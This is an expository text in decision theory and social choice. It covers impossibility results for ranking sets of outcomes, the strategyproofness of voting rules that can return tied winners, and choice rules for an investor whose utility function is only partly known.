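Strict independence requires that a set strictly better than another remain strictly better when the same new outcome is added to both. Barberà and Pattanaik (1984) showed in *Extending an order on a Set to the power set* that this condition cannot hold together with set dominance, even with only three outcomes. Set dominance ranks {A} above {A, B}, so adding C to both makes {A, C} strictly better than {A, B, C}. Set dominance also ranks {B, C} above {C}, so adding A to both makes {A, B, C} strictly better than {A, C}, which contradicts the first ranking.

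This argument uses neither completeness nor transitivity, so allowing some sets to be unranked does not avoid the contradiction. It also needs only simple dominance, which says that if outcome A is better than outcome B, then A is better than {A, B} and {A, B} is better than B. Ordinary independence avoids the contradiction because it allows {A, C} and {A, B, C} to tie.

With four outcomes, an agent cannot satisfy both ordinary independence and neutrality. Under neutrality, how two sets compare depends only on how the outcomes in one rank against the outcomes in the other. So an agent who prefers B to {A, C} must also prefer C to {A, D}, because both comparisons are between a certain outcome and a set containing one better outcome and one worse.

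Neutrality requires four comparisons to have the same result: {A, C} against B, {B, D} against C, {A, D} against B, and {A, D} against C. Because D is worse than A, B and C, step 1 of the proof shows that B is not better than {A, C}. Because A is better than B, C and D, step 2 shows that {B, D} is not better than C. So all four comparisons must be ties. But then {A, D} ties with both B and C, which is impossible.

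With only three outcomes, a ranking can satisfy set dominance, independence and neutrality. Barberà and colleagues give one that has A at the top, followed by {A, B}. {A, C}, B and {A, B, C} tie for third, followed by {B, C} and finally C.

Neutrality suits an agent who knows only the order of the outcomes, but it is a strong requirement for one who also has some idea of the distances between them. If A is worth 10, B 9, C 1 and D 0, an agent can reasonably prefer B to {A, D} and {A, D} to C.

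### Keeping only the independence the lemma needs

Bossert and Slinko avoid the impossibility by applying independence only when the two sets have the same worst outcome and the new outcome is better than everything in both, or when they have the same best outcome and the new outcome is worse than everything in both. The lemma still holds because its proof uses independence only in these cases. The contradiction no longer follows because C and {B, E} have different best outcomes and different worst outcomes.

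A complete and transitive ranking satisfies set dominance and this weaker axiom if and only if it compares sets by their best and worst outcomes and always ranks a set higher when one of these improves and the other stays fixed. These rankings form the same family that Ben Larbi and colleagues reach by adding the strict counterpart of β. The family includes the worst-then-best rule, which compares worst outcomes and uses best outcomes only to break ties.

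Kannai and Peleg's theorem implies that every rule in this family must violate full independence for some sets when there are six outcomes. The worst-then-best rule violates it with only four. It ranks {B} above {A, C} because B is better than C. Adding D to both sets gives them the same worst outcome, so the rule compares their best outcomes and ranks {A, C, D} above {B, D}.

Barberà and colleagues mistakenly state in their survey that the worst-then-best rule satisfies independence, and they use the axiom to characterize the rule. They make the same claim for the best-then-worst rule, which violates independence because it ranks {B, D} above C but ranks {A, C} above {A, B, D} once A is added to both. Both results come from Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *Choice under complete uncertainty*. Arlegi (2003), in *A note on Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu's "Choice under complete uncertainty"*,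 gives a counterexample and a new characterization of the two rules that keeps as many of the original axioms as possible. Maly (2022), in *Ranking Sets of Objects: The Complexity of Avoiding Impossibility Results*, credits Arlegi with finding the error and notes that the version of the survey published in 2004 also contains it.

A reader could find the error from the survey alone. Both rules are complete and transitive and satisfy set dominance, so they cannot satisfy independence, by Kannai and Peleg's theorem, which the survey proves a few pages earlier.

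The survey's axioms for the worst-then-best rule are simple dominance, independence and two further conditions. These axioms are inconsistent when there are four or more outcomes. One of the two further conditions ranks any certain outcome above a pair containing one better and one worse outcome, so B is better than {A, C}. By independence, adding D to both sets leaves {B, D} at least as good as {A, C, D}. The lemma also holds under simple dominance, so {A, C, D} ties with {A, D}. {B, D} is therefore at least as good as {A, D}, but the other condition ranks {A, D} above {B, D}.

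### Rules that count the middle outcomes

Other rules don't satisfy independence, and the lemma doesn't hold for them, so outcomes between the extremes can matter. Barberà and colleagues describe two such rules, leximin and leximax, which Pattanaik and Peleg characterized in 1984. Leximin compares the worst outcomes of two sets. If they are the same, it removes them and compares the next worst, and so on. If one set runs out first, the set with outcomes left is better. Leximax starts from the best outcomes and works down, and the set that runs out first is better.

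Leximin ranks {A, B, D} above {A, C, D}, because D is common to both and B is better than C. This answers the complaint that rules based on extremes treat these sets as equally good. But leximin violates independence with three outcomes. It ranks {B, C} above {C}, because C is common to both and {B, C} has B left over. Adding A to both sets reverses the ranking, putting {A, C} above {A, B, C}, because after removing C leximin compares A with B. Leximax also violates independence. It ranks {A} above {A, B}, but adding C to both sets reverses the ranking, putting {A, B, C} above {A, C}.

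Pattanaik and Peleg's axioms for leximin are set dominance, neutrality and two limited forms of independence. The first form requires two sets to keep their order when the same outcome is added to both and is worse than everything in either. The second requires two sets with no members in common to keep their order when any new outcome is added to both. The axioms for leximax are the same, except that the first form of independence applies when the added outcome is better than everything in either set. With at least four outcomes, leximin is the only transitive ranking that satisfies the first list of axioms, and leximax is the only one that satisfies the second. Pattanaik and Peleg do not have to assume completeness, because it follows from the axioms.

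Both rules are as extreme as the plain worst-case and best-case rules in most choices. Leximin ranks a gamble below any guaranteed outcome that is even slightly better than the gamble's worst outcome, and it compares the other outcomes only when the worst ones are identical.

#### Medians and averages

A median rule treats a set as being as good as its middle outcome, or as its two middle outcomes if it has an even number of members. Shmuel Nitzan and Pattanaik characterized these rules in 1984, using axioms that treat good and bad outcomes symmetrically. To see why such axioms lead to the median, suppose {A, B, C} were better than B. By neutrality, {D, E, F} would then be better than E. But symmetry requires the first comparison to reverse when the order of the outcomes is reversed, so E would also be better than {D, E, F}, which is a contradiction. Assuming that B is better than {A, B,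 C} leads to a contradiction in the same way, so the two must tie.

Another axiom extends this to larger sets. It says that two tied sets stay tied when both gain one outcome better than everything in them and one worse. Since C ties with {B, C, D}, adding A and E to both makes {A, C, E} tie with {A, B, C, D, E}. {A, C, E} also ties with C, so {A, B, C, D, E} ties with C too.

Averaging is the most familiar way to count every outcome. In *Ranking Completely Uncertain Decisions by the Uniform Expected Utility Criterion*, Gravel, Marchant and Arunava Sen characterize the rules that compare sets by expected utility, with every outcome in a set equally likely. Such a rule satisfies set dominance, because adding an outcome better than all the others always raises the average.

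Both kinds of rule violate independence in the following example. Let A be worth 10, B 9 and D 0, and suppose the median rule scores a set with two middle outcomes by the midpoint of their values.

| Set | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 10 | 10 |
| {A, B} | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| {A, D} | 5 | 5 |
| {A, B, D} | 9 | 6.3 |

Both rules rank {A} above {A, B}, but when D is added to both sets, they rank {A, B, D} above {A, D}. Someone who treats a set as a fair draw from its members, so that including B makes D less likely, should therefore reject independence, and the theorem is then not a problem for them.

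Both rules have drawbacks. The median rule treats {A, B, D} as exactly as good as getting B for certain, however bad D is. An equally weighted average depends on how finely the agent divides up the outcomes. For example, splitting D into two outcomes, each worth 0 or nearly 0, lowers the average of {A, D} from 5 to about 3.3.

*Conditional expected utility criteria for decision making under ignorance or objective ambiguity* (Gravel, Marchant and Sen, 2018) gives each outcome a fixed positive weight, which can differ between outcomes, and scores a set by the weighted average over its members. An agent could halve the weights of the two new outcomes and leave the average at 5. But these weights act like rough probabilities, and an agent in complete ignorance has no grounds for choosing them.

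### Weakening set dominance

An agent can also keep full independence and relax set dominance. The plain worst-case rule is complete and transitive. It also satisfies independence, because if the same outcome is added to two sets, the set that had the better worst outcome will still have one at least as good as the other's. But the rule ranks {A, B} and {B} equally, even though the first could lead to a better outcome.

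A small change fixes this failure. The agent compares worst outcomes first and, when they are the same, prefers a set with several members to a single certain outcome. This rule satisfies simple dominance, since {A, B} is now better than B. It also satisfies independence, because both sets have several members after gaining a new outcome, so only their worst outcomes matter. Set dominance still fails for larger sets, because the rule does not rank {A, B, C} above {B, C}.

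The repair is limited because it gives weight only to the first chance of something better than the worst outcome and ignores every later one. An agent who accepts simple dominance presumably does so because better possibilities are worth having, and that reason applies equally to larger sets.

### Leaving some sets unranked

Kannai and Peleg noted that an incomplete ranking can satisfy both of their axioms in full. Their example is the ranking from the previous section, which places one set above another exactly when its best or worst outcome is better and neither is worse. This ranking leaves {A, D} and {B, C} unranked.

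For six outcomes, the lemma reduces the 63 sets to 21 combinations of best and worst outcome. This ranking settles 175 of the 210 comparisons between different combinations. The other 35 are between a riskier set and a safer one, and agents often want advice on just such choices. In Schwarz's example of a bet that either wins a million pounds or loses a penny, the ranking doesn't order accepting and refusing, so both are maximal.

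Maly observes that any transitive ranking of all the sets that satisfies set dominance and independence must contain this ranking, so an agent who accepts those conditions must accept every comparison it makes. The agent may be able to add further comparisons. With outcomes A to D, for instance, they can rank {A, C} above B, and Step 1 of the proof excludes only the opposite preference.

Walter Bossert showed in 1989 that if a transitive ranking satisfies neutrality as well as set dominance and independence, it must be the incomplete ranking just described. Barberà and colleagues extend his proof from five outcomes to four. Their statement of the theorem mentions only simple dominance, but their proof uses full set dominance. Simple dominance is not enough, because the modified worst-case rule above satisfies it along with independence and neutrality, and that rule is complete.

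The theorem matters for the view that gaps in preferences are rational only if the agent could fill them without violating other requirements. If set dominance and independence are among those requirements, an agent with six strictly ranked outcomes cannot fill all the gaps between sets. Defenders of complete rankings must therefore say which axiom to give up, since keeping both means accepting permanent gaps. Independence is easier to doubt, because the fair-draw example gives a definite reason to violate it. That reason is missing in complete ignorance, where leaving the riskier and safer sets unranked seems better supported than choosing a rule only because it ranks them.

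### Ranking only the sets that matter

The theorem assumes that the agent must rank every set built from the six outcomes, but a real decision problem may contain only a few of those sets. Leaving out even one set can restore consistency, depending on which set it is. Maly reports that a complete ranking satisfying both axioms exists if the agent need not rank {E, F}. Step 1 of the proof relies on a tie between {B, E, F} and {B, F}, and one direction of that tie comes from adding B to {E, F} and {F}. Leaving out a set that contains both A and F does not help, because the proof never uses such a set.

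If no two sets share an outcome, the axioms are always consistent because neither applies. Bob's choice between Mary's class and Carl's lessons is like this, so the axioms give him no guidance. Even if he prefers A to B, they would not require him to rank {A} above {B} unless {A, B} were also among the sets, because the usual argument uses that set. Maly therefore also considers the extension rule, an axiom that ranks single-outcome sets in the same order as their outcomes.

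Between these extremes, it can be hard to tell whether a suitable ranking exists. Maly and Stefan Woltran showed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed ranking satisfies the axioms, but no known method quickly determines in every case whether such a ranking exists. Maly's later results cover further versions in which the sets are listed in full.

| Question about a given list of sets | With independence | With strict independence |
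|---|---|---|
| Is there a complete ranking for one given order of the outcomes? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is there a complete ranking for every order of the outcomes? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there an incomplete ranking for one given order? | Always | Quick to decide |
| Is there an incomplete ranking for every order? | Always | coNP-complete |

The second question matters to someone who must choose a method before learning how its users rank the outcomes. Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, because a positive answer requires a suitable set ranking for every possible order of the outcomes. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check but may be hard to find.

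Maly's hardness proofs use the same opposing constraints as the impossibility theorem. When the ranking must satisfy strict independence and have no ties, including suitable sets that contain the worst outcome, E, forces the agent to rank {B, C, D} above C, while including suitable sets that contain the best outcome, A, forces the opposite order. Maly represents each true-or-false variable in a logical formula by two sets, whose order encodes the variable's value. Further sets make the ranking circular whenever those values make the formula false. Finding a consistent ranking is therefore at least as hard as finding values that make the formula true.

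These results concern the worst case, and an agent with only a few actions can try the possible rankings. Another approach could be to allow an incomplete ranking of all the sets and require completeness only among the available actions. This would stop the agent from satisfying the axioms merely because the relevant sets are missing from the list. Maly leaves this approach for future work.

### Knowing which outcomes are more likely

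An agent may be able to say which outcomes of an action are more likely without giving any probabilities. *Uncertainty with ordinal likelihood information* (Alcalde-Unzu, Arlegi and Ballester, 2012) describes each action by a list of its outcomes from most to least likely. The agent cannot say how much more likely one outcome is than another, or compare likelihoods across actions.

The extra information creates a new impossibility with only three outcomes. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues consider three conditions:

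- Moving a better outcome to a more likely position, in exchange for a worse one, improves the action.
- Adding a least likely outcome improves the action if the new outcome is better than all the others, and worsens it if it is worse than all the others.
- If one list is better than a second, and a third is better than a fourth, then the first followed by the third is at least as good as the second followed by the fourth.

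The notation (C, B) means an action whose more likely outcome is C and whose less likely outcome is B. The second condition makes (C, B) better than (C), and (A) better than (A, B). The third condition then makes (C, B, A) at least as good as (C, A, B). But the first condition makes (C, A, B) better than (C, B, A), because A is in a more likely position.

Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues blame the third condition, because an addition matters less at the end of a long list than at the end of a short one. They replace it with an independence axiom for lists of equal length. Adding equally good outcomes at the same position in both lists must not change how the lists rank against each other. This axiom is compatible with versions of set dominance and neutrality, even with infinitely many outcomes.

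The axioms are consistent here mainly because of the equal-length restriction. For sets of equal size, leximin satisfies set dominance, neutrality and independence even without information about likelihood. Kannai and Peleg's contradiction depends on comparing a single outcome with a pair, which an axiom for sets of equal size does not cover.

Taking likelihood into account makes new rules possible. One, like Boutilier's rule, starts with what is most likely. It compares each action's most likely outcome, then the second most likely if those are equally good, and so on. Two other rules start from the best or the worst outcomes and use likelihood to break ties before moving to the next outcome.

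Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues also characterize rules that take a weighted average, with larger weights on more likely outcomes. The agent must still decide how much larger to make those weights, because different weights can fit the same information but lead to different choices, as 10 and 30 per cent chances of rain did in the umbrella example.

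## A voter whose ballot leaves several possible winners

Elections can end in ties, so a voter who knows how everyone else will vote may still have to choose between sets of possible winners. Suppose x, y and z are candidates under plurality rule, where each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. The voter prefers x to y and y to z, and cannot predict how officials will settle a tie.

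| Other people's votes for x, y, z | Outcome set if the voter names x | Outcome set if the voter names y |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 3 | {x, y} | {y} |
| 1, 4, 5 | {z} | {y, z} |
| 4, 4, 5 | {x, z} | {y, z} |
| 4, 5, 5 | {x, y, z} | {y} |

With votes of 4, 5 and 3, naming x is clearly better, because x might then win instead of y. With votes of 1, 4 and 5, x cannot win, so naming y is better. The other two cases are harder to judge.

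A voter manipulates a rule by submitting a ballot that misstates their preferences and getting a better result by doing so. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever do this. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a rule for three or more candidates never returns a tie, it is strategyproof only if some candidate can never win or one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins.

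Brandt and Brill point out in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Strategyproofness of Irresolute Social Choice Functions* that ruling out ties is a strong assumption. If two voters disagree about two candidates, a rule that picks a single winner from the ballots alone must favour one of the voters or one of the candidates. But if ties are allowed, whether a rule is strategyproof depends on how voters rank sets of possible winners.

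### The Kelly, Fishburn and Gärdenfors rankings

Three ways of ranking sets, all from the 1970s, are standard in this field. Suppose the voter ranks all candidates without ties, and S and T are different sets of candidates.

- **Kelly:** S is better than T if every member of S is at least as good as every member of T.
- **Fishburn:** S is better than T if the candidates only in S are better than all the members of T, and the candidates in both sets are better than those only in T.
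- **Gärdenfors:** If one set contains the other, the condition is the same as Fishburn's. Otherwise, S is better than T if every candidate only in S is better than every candidate only in T.

Each ranking makes all the comparisons of the one before it and adds some more.

| Comparison | Kelly | Fishburn | Gärdenfors |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} and {y} | {x, y} is better | {x, y} is better | {x, y} is better |
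| {x, y} and {x, y, z} | Unranked | {x, y} is better | {x, y} is better |
| {x, z} and {y, z} | Unranked | Unranked | {x, z} is better |
| {x, z} and {y} | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |

Kelly's ranking suits a voter who knows nothing about how officials break ties. The officials might pick y from {x, y} but x from {x, y, z}, perhaps because a coin settles two-way ties and a committee settles larger ones. So the voter cannot be sure that removing z helps.

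Fishburn's ranking suits a voter who knows that a chairperson will break ties by a fixed ranking, but not which one. Suppose the voter prefers x to y and y to z. If the chairperson would pick x or y from {x, y, z}, they would pick the same candidate from {x, y}. If they would pick z, removing z helps the voter. Fishburn's ranking therefore places {x, y} above {x, y, z}. It cannot place {x, z} above {y, z}, because a chairperson who ranks y first, z second and x last would pick z from {x, z} and y from {y, z}. A lottery that gives each candidate a fixed but unknown weight leads to the same ranking.

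Fishburn's comparisons are exactly those that follow from set dominance and transitivity. In lecture slides on the survey by Barberà and colleagues, Ulle Endriss calls them the Gärdenfors principle, so the names vary.

Gärdenfors justified his ranking by arguing that a voter can ignore whatever two options have in common. Since z could win in both {x, z} and {y, z}, the voter should compare only x and y. Brandt and Brill know of no tie-breaking lottery that supports this ranking, and some lotteries reverse it. Suppose x is worth 10, y 9 and z 0, and the lottery gives y nine times the weight of x or z. Then z wins half the time against x but only a tenth of the time against y, so {x, z} averages 5 and {y, z} averages 8.1. A fair draw would favour {x, z}, but fair draws can contradict the ranking when the sets differ in size. If a is worth 10, b 9, c 8 and d 0, Gärdenfors's ranking places {a,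 d} above {b, c, d}, although {a, d} averages 5 and {b, c, d} averages about 5.7.

Because {x, z} and {y} have no candidate in common, all three rankings place one set above the other only if every member of it is better than every member of the other. They leave this pair unranked, since x is better than y and y is better than z. If z is worth 0, x is worth 10 and the draw is fair, the voter should prefer {y} only if y is worth more than 5. No voter under plurality rule faces exactly this choice, but the choice between {x, y, z} and {y} in the first table is similar. All three rankings leave that pair unranked too, and with the same values and a fair draw, the voter should again prefer {y} only if y is worth more than 5.

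### How the set ranking decides what counts as manipulation

A rule is strategyproof under a set ranking if a false ballot never gives a voter a set that ranks above the one their honest ballot would give. A ranking that makes more comparisons therefore allows more manipulation.

Brandt and Brill illustrate this with the Pareto rule, which eliminates a candidate only if every voter prefers some particular other candidate. Suppose four voters have these preferences, from best to worst:

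| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | c, d, b, a |
| 2 | c, d, a, b |
| 3 and 4 | a, b, c, d |

Everyone prefers c to d, so the outcome set is {a, b, c}. If voter 1 instead submits d, c, a, b, then d enters the outcome set and b drops out, because every ballot now ranks a above b. The new set is {a, c, d}. Voter 1 prefers d to b, so this is a gain under Gärdenfors's ranking. It is not a gain under Fishburn's, because c is in both sets and voter 1 prefers c to d. The Pareto rule is strategyproof under Fishburn's ranking, so whether voters can manipulate it depends on which ranking describes them.

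### The Duggan and Schwartz theorem

Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, use a much broader definition of manipulation. Their theorem covers any rule for three or more candidates that returns a non-empty, countable set of winners for every combination of strict rankings. No such rule satisfies all four of these conditions:

- **Nonmanipulability.** No voter ever has a false ballot that meets the following test: for every lottery over the honest outcome set and every lottery over the false one, some utility function that fits the voter's true ranking gives the false ballot the higher expected utility. Each lottery gives every member of its set some chance, and the utility function may differ from one pair of lotteries to another.
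- **Citizens' sovereignty.** Every candidate is among the winners for some combination of ballots.
- **Nondictatorship.** There is no voter whose favourite is always the only winner.
- **Residual resoluteness.** Suppose all voters but one submit the same ranking, with x first and y second, and the remaining voter either agrees or only swaps x and y. Then there is a single winner.

A false ballot meets the test exactly when it would benefit an extreme optimist, who looks only at the best possible winner, or an extreme pessimist, who looks only at the worst. Suppose y is certain to win if the voter is honest, while a false ballot gives x a 1 per cent chance of winning and z a 99 per cent chance. If x is worth 1,000 to the voter, y 1 and z 0, the false ballot is worth 10 on average and the honest one 1. However small the chance of x winning, the false ballot is worthwhile if the voter values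 x highly enough. Likewise, a false ballot that rules out the worst possible winner is worthwhile if the voter values that candidate low enough.

In a more familiar version of the theorem, if every candidate can be the sole winner, and neither optimists nor pessimists can gain from a false ballot, then some voter is a weak dictator, whose favourite is always among the winners. Ianovski (2016), in *Two statements of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem*, traces this version to Alan Taylor and proves that its conditions are equivalent to those of Duggan and Schwartz's original 1992 theorem. A weak dictator need not have much power. For example, the omninomination rule selects every candidate who is somebody's favourite, so all voters are weak dictators under it.

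The theorem allows voters to disagree about how a tie will be broken. Duggan and Schwartz give the example of the 1824 US presidential election, which the House of Representatives settled with a result that surprised some voters more than others. Earlier theorems about lotteries assumed that everyone had the same beliefs about the odds.

The theorem does depend on treating unranked sets as possible gains. Take three voters with these preferences:

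| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z |
| 2 | y, z, x |
| 3 | z, x, y |

The Condorcet rule elects the candidate who beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one, and otherwise returns all the candidates. Here x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, so the rule returns all three. If voter 1 submits y, x, z, then y beats both rivals and is the only winner. A pessimist would benefit from this, because z can no longer win. But {x, y, z} and {y} are unranked under the Kelly, Fishburn and Gärdenfors rankings, so the false ballot is not manipulation under any of them.

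Duggan and Schwartz's test also counts the opposite change, from {y} to {x, y, z}, because an optimist would benefit from it. They acknowledge that a stricter test changes the result. If a single utility function had to favour the false ballot under every pair of lotteries, the Condorcet rule for three voters and three candidates would satisfy all four conditions.

### Strategyproof rules under Kelly's ranking

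Brandt (2010), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, proves a positive result. A rule is set-monotonic if moving a losing candidate down a ballot never changes the set of winners. When voters have strict preferences, every set-monotonic rule is strategyproof under Kelly's ranking. The proof builds a third ballot that would have to give two different results:

1. Suppose the honest ballot gives H, and a false ballot gives a set F that is better under Kelly's ranking. Let m be the member of F that the voter likes least. Every member of F is then at least as good as m, and no member of H is better than m.
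2. On the third ballot, put m and everyone the voter prefers to m at the top, in the order of the false ballot. Put everyone else below them in the voter's true order.
3. Compared with the honest ballot, no member of H has fallen below anyone they were above. Set-monotonicity, applied one swap at a time, implies that the third ballot gives H.
4. Compared with the false ballot, no member of F has fallen below anyone they were above, so the third ballot also gives F. But F and H are different sets.

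The top cycle, a set-monotonic rule, returns every candidate who can be linked to each of the others by a chain of head-to-head wins or ties. The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set are more selective rules that also use majority comparisons. The Borda rule gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below them on each ballot. The next table combines Brandt and Brill's results with Brandt's report that plurality and the Borda rule fail even under Kelly's ranking.

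| Rule | Strategyproof under Kelly? | Under Fishburn? | Under Gärdenfors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omninomination, Condorcet, top cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pareto | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimal covering set, bipartisan set | Yes | No | No |
| Plurality, Borda | No | No | No |

In one of Brandt and Brill's examples of failure under Fishburn's ranking, a voter whose favourites are d and e can turn {a, b, c} into {a, b, c, d, e} under both the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set. Kelly's ranking does not count this as a gain, although the voter has given both favourites a chance of winning.

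A rule can be strategyproof only because voters cannot compare its outcome sets. Brandt notes that this is true of any rule whose outcome sets always contain more than half the candidates plus one. Any two such sets share at least two candidates, and Kelly's ranking cannot compare different sets that do. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare, 2026) finds a related effect when the alternatives lie on a line and each voter prefers those further from a least-liked point. Strategyproof rules that pick a single point must pick one end of the line. When the outcomes are intervals of fixed length and the set ranking is incomplete, a strategyproof rule can also choose an interval in the middle, because voters may be unable to compare the two extreme intervals.

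The positive results also hold only for strict preferences. Brandt shows that if voters can be indifferent between candidates and there are more than two candidates, no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is strategyproof under Kelly's ranking. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer argue in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (2021) that the remaining strategyproof rules are too indecisive to be attractive.

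### Voters who know only the likely winners

Voters seldom know every other ballot, but a poll may tell them who would win. *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori, 2025) studies voters who know only the set of winners their honest ballot would give. Such a voter manipulates only if a false ballot would give a better set in at least one case that fits this information, and the same set or a better one in every other case. If the voter's preferences don't rank the new set against the honest one in some case, the false ballot does not count as manipulation.

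Under Kelly's ranking, this does not protect the Borda rule with three or more candidates, or plurality with at least three candidates and four voters. A plurality voter who knows that z would win alone can safely switch their vote from x to y. The switch either changes nothing or produces {y, z}, which the voter prefers to {z}.

Negative plurality, where each voter vetoes one candidate and those with the fewest vetoes win, does better. With at least four candidates, voters who know only the outcome set cannot manipulate it under Kelly's ranking, but often can under Fishburn's. Suppose ten people vote on a, b, c and d, and a voter who prefers them in that order knows that vetoing d would give {a, b, c}. Those three would then be tied with 0, 1 or 2 vetoes each, leaving d with 10, 7 or 4. In every case, vetoing c instead makes a and b the only winners. Fishburn's ranking places {a, b} above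 {a, b, c}, but Kelly's does not rank them.

### Choosing between unranked ballots

In the Condorcet example, voter 1 chooses between an honest ballot that gives {x, y, z} and a false one that gives {y}. If the voter knows only their order of preference, both ballots are maximal, and they may submit either. The lack of a clear gain from lying therefore makes an honest vote permissible, but it is not a reason to prefer one, because honesty offers no clear gain over lying either.

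A voter usually knows more than the order of their preferences. If x is worth 10 to them, y 9 and z 0, the honest ballot has the higher average value only if x is more than nine times as likely as z to win the tie. A voter with no reason to expect such odds should submit the false ballot. If y is worth only 1, the honest ballot is better unless z is more than nine times as likely as x to win. The voter may also know something about how officials break ties. For example, a voter who knows that a chairperson follows a fixed ranking can use Fishburn's comparisons as well as Kelly's.

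A guarantee of strategyproofness can be useful to someone designing an election without settling how an individual should vote. In *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, Brandt and Lederer (2024) distinguish two tests, each of which a voting rule passes if no false ballot succeeds. The strong test counts a false ballot as successful if it raises expected utility for at least one utility function that fits the voter's ranking, while the weak test requires a gain for all of them. A rule that passes only the weak test may still let a particular voter gain from a false ballot, depending on how much that voter values each candidate.

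A voter may also vote sincerely because they think it wrong to misstate their preferences, or because they doubt their information about the other ballots. A strong objection to lying can make the sincere ballot the better choice, but a mild one may leave the ballots unranked, just as the ten-cent fare rise left the picnic and bowling unranked.

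## An investor whose utility function is only partly known

A voter who knows only that x is better than y and y is better than z can give y any utility between those of x and z. An investor can often narrow such a range by comparing a few simple gambles. Suppose the investor finds £50 for sure at least as good as a 40 per cent chance of £100, and an 80 per cent chance of £100 at least as good as £50. If the utility of £0 is 0 and the utility of £100 is 1, the two gambles have expected utilities of 0.4 and 0.8, so the investor knows only that the utility of £50, written t, is from 0.4 to 0.8.

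Every t in this range gives an admissible utility function, which is one consistent with everything known about the investor's preferences. The investor must choose one of three options:

- X pays £50 for sure.
- Y pays £100 with a 60 per cent chance and otherwise nothing.
- W pays £50 with a 50 per cent chance, £100 with a 28 per cent chance and otherwise nothing.

The investor knows all the probabilities, so the expected utility of each option depends only on t.

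| Option | Expected utility | If t = 0.4 | If t = 0.6 | If t = 0.8 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | t | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| W | 0.5t + 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

The investor prefers one option to another if the first is at least as good under every admissible utility function and better under at least one. By this rule, the investor does not prefer any of the three options to another, so all three are maximal. X is better than Y if t is above 0.6 and worse if t is below it. W is better than X only if t is below 0.56, and better than Y only if t is above 0.64.

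An option is V-admissible if it is best under at least one admissible utility function. X is best if t is 0.6 or more, and Y is best if t is 0.6 or less. W is at least as good as X only if t is 0.56 or less, and at least as good as Y only if t is 0.64 or more. W is therefore never best, and only X and Y are V-admissible.

Maximin scores each option by its lowest expected utility under any admissible utility function, then picks the option with the highest score. The lowest values are 0.4 for X, 0.6 for Y and 0.48 for W, so maximin picks Y. This guards against uncertainty about t, but not against financial risk. Maximin prefers Y, a gamble that leaves the investor with nothing 40 per cent of the time, to a certain £50 because Y's expected utility does not depend on t.

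Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available and picks the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. If t is 0.4, Y is best, X falls short of it by 0.2 and W by 0.12. If t is 0.8, X is best, Y falls short of it by 0.2 and W by 0.12. Values of t between these give smaller shortfalls. The largest regret is therefore 0.12 for W and 0.2 for X and Y, so the rule picks W, even though W is not best under any admissible utility function.

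### Comparing ranges of value

A simpler method, called interval dominance, compares the options' ranges of possible values. It rejects an option if its highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of another. X is worth between 0.4 and 0.8, W between 0.48 and 0.68, and Y exactly 0.6. Each range overlaps the other two, so interval dominance rejects none of the options.

The method also fails to reject options that are clearly worse. Suppose the investor could get £50 by filling in a tedious form, which lowers the utility of the prize by 0.05. This option is worth t − 0.05, which lies between 0.35 and 0.75. Its range overlaps the range for X almost completely, but X is better by 0.05 whatever t is. Interval dominance does not reject the option because it compares only the ranges, even though the same unknown determines both values, as with Bob's steady and slow progress.

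Maximin also reduces each option to a range, and compares only the lower ends. It happens to rank X above X with the form, since 0.4 is more than 0.35. But two options can have the same lowest value even though one is better under every other admissible function. For example, maximin ranks X equal to a 40 per cent chance of £100, which is worth 0.4. X is also worth 0.4 when t is 0.4, but it is better for every higher t.

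Maximality, V-admissibility and minimax regret avoid these problems by comparing options under one utility function at a time, and they differ only in how they use the results.

### Should anyone choose W?

The philosopher Isaac Levi, who introduced V-admissibility, would exclude W. In his view, an agent torn between several ways of valuing outcomes should treat each as permissible to act on until the conflict is resolved. An option is acceptable only if at least one of these valuations ranks it at the top of the available options. An investor can defend W against X only by saying that £50 is worth little, and against Y only by saying that it is worth a lot, but no single value of t supports both claims. Sen's standard is more permissive and allows W because W is maximal.

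Levi proposed a parallel test, E-admissibility, for agents who are sure of their utilities but unsure of the probabilities. It rejects an action unless the action maximizes expected utility under at least one probability distribution consistent with the agent's information (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018, *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*). Prospectism, a rule for choosing between boxes whose prizes cannot be compared, applies the same idea to values instead of probabilities.

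Two further arguments support Levi. If the investor assigned probabilities to the possible values of t and averaged each option's value over them, the result would equal the option's value at the average t, because the formulas in the table are linear in t. The average t must lie between 0.4 and 0.8, and W is not best anywhere in that range, so no assignment of probabilities could make W the best choice.

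The other argument is that tossing a fair coin to decide between X and Y is a better compromise than W. The coin toss gives the investor a 50 per cent chance of £50, a 30 per cent chance of £100 and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. Compared with W, it moves two percentage points of probability from £0 to £100 and changes nothing else, so its expected utility is 0.02 higher for every value of t. Its greatest regret is 0.1, compared with 0.12 for W, so even an investor who uses minimax regret should toss the coin.

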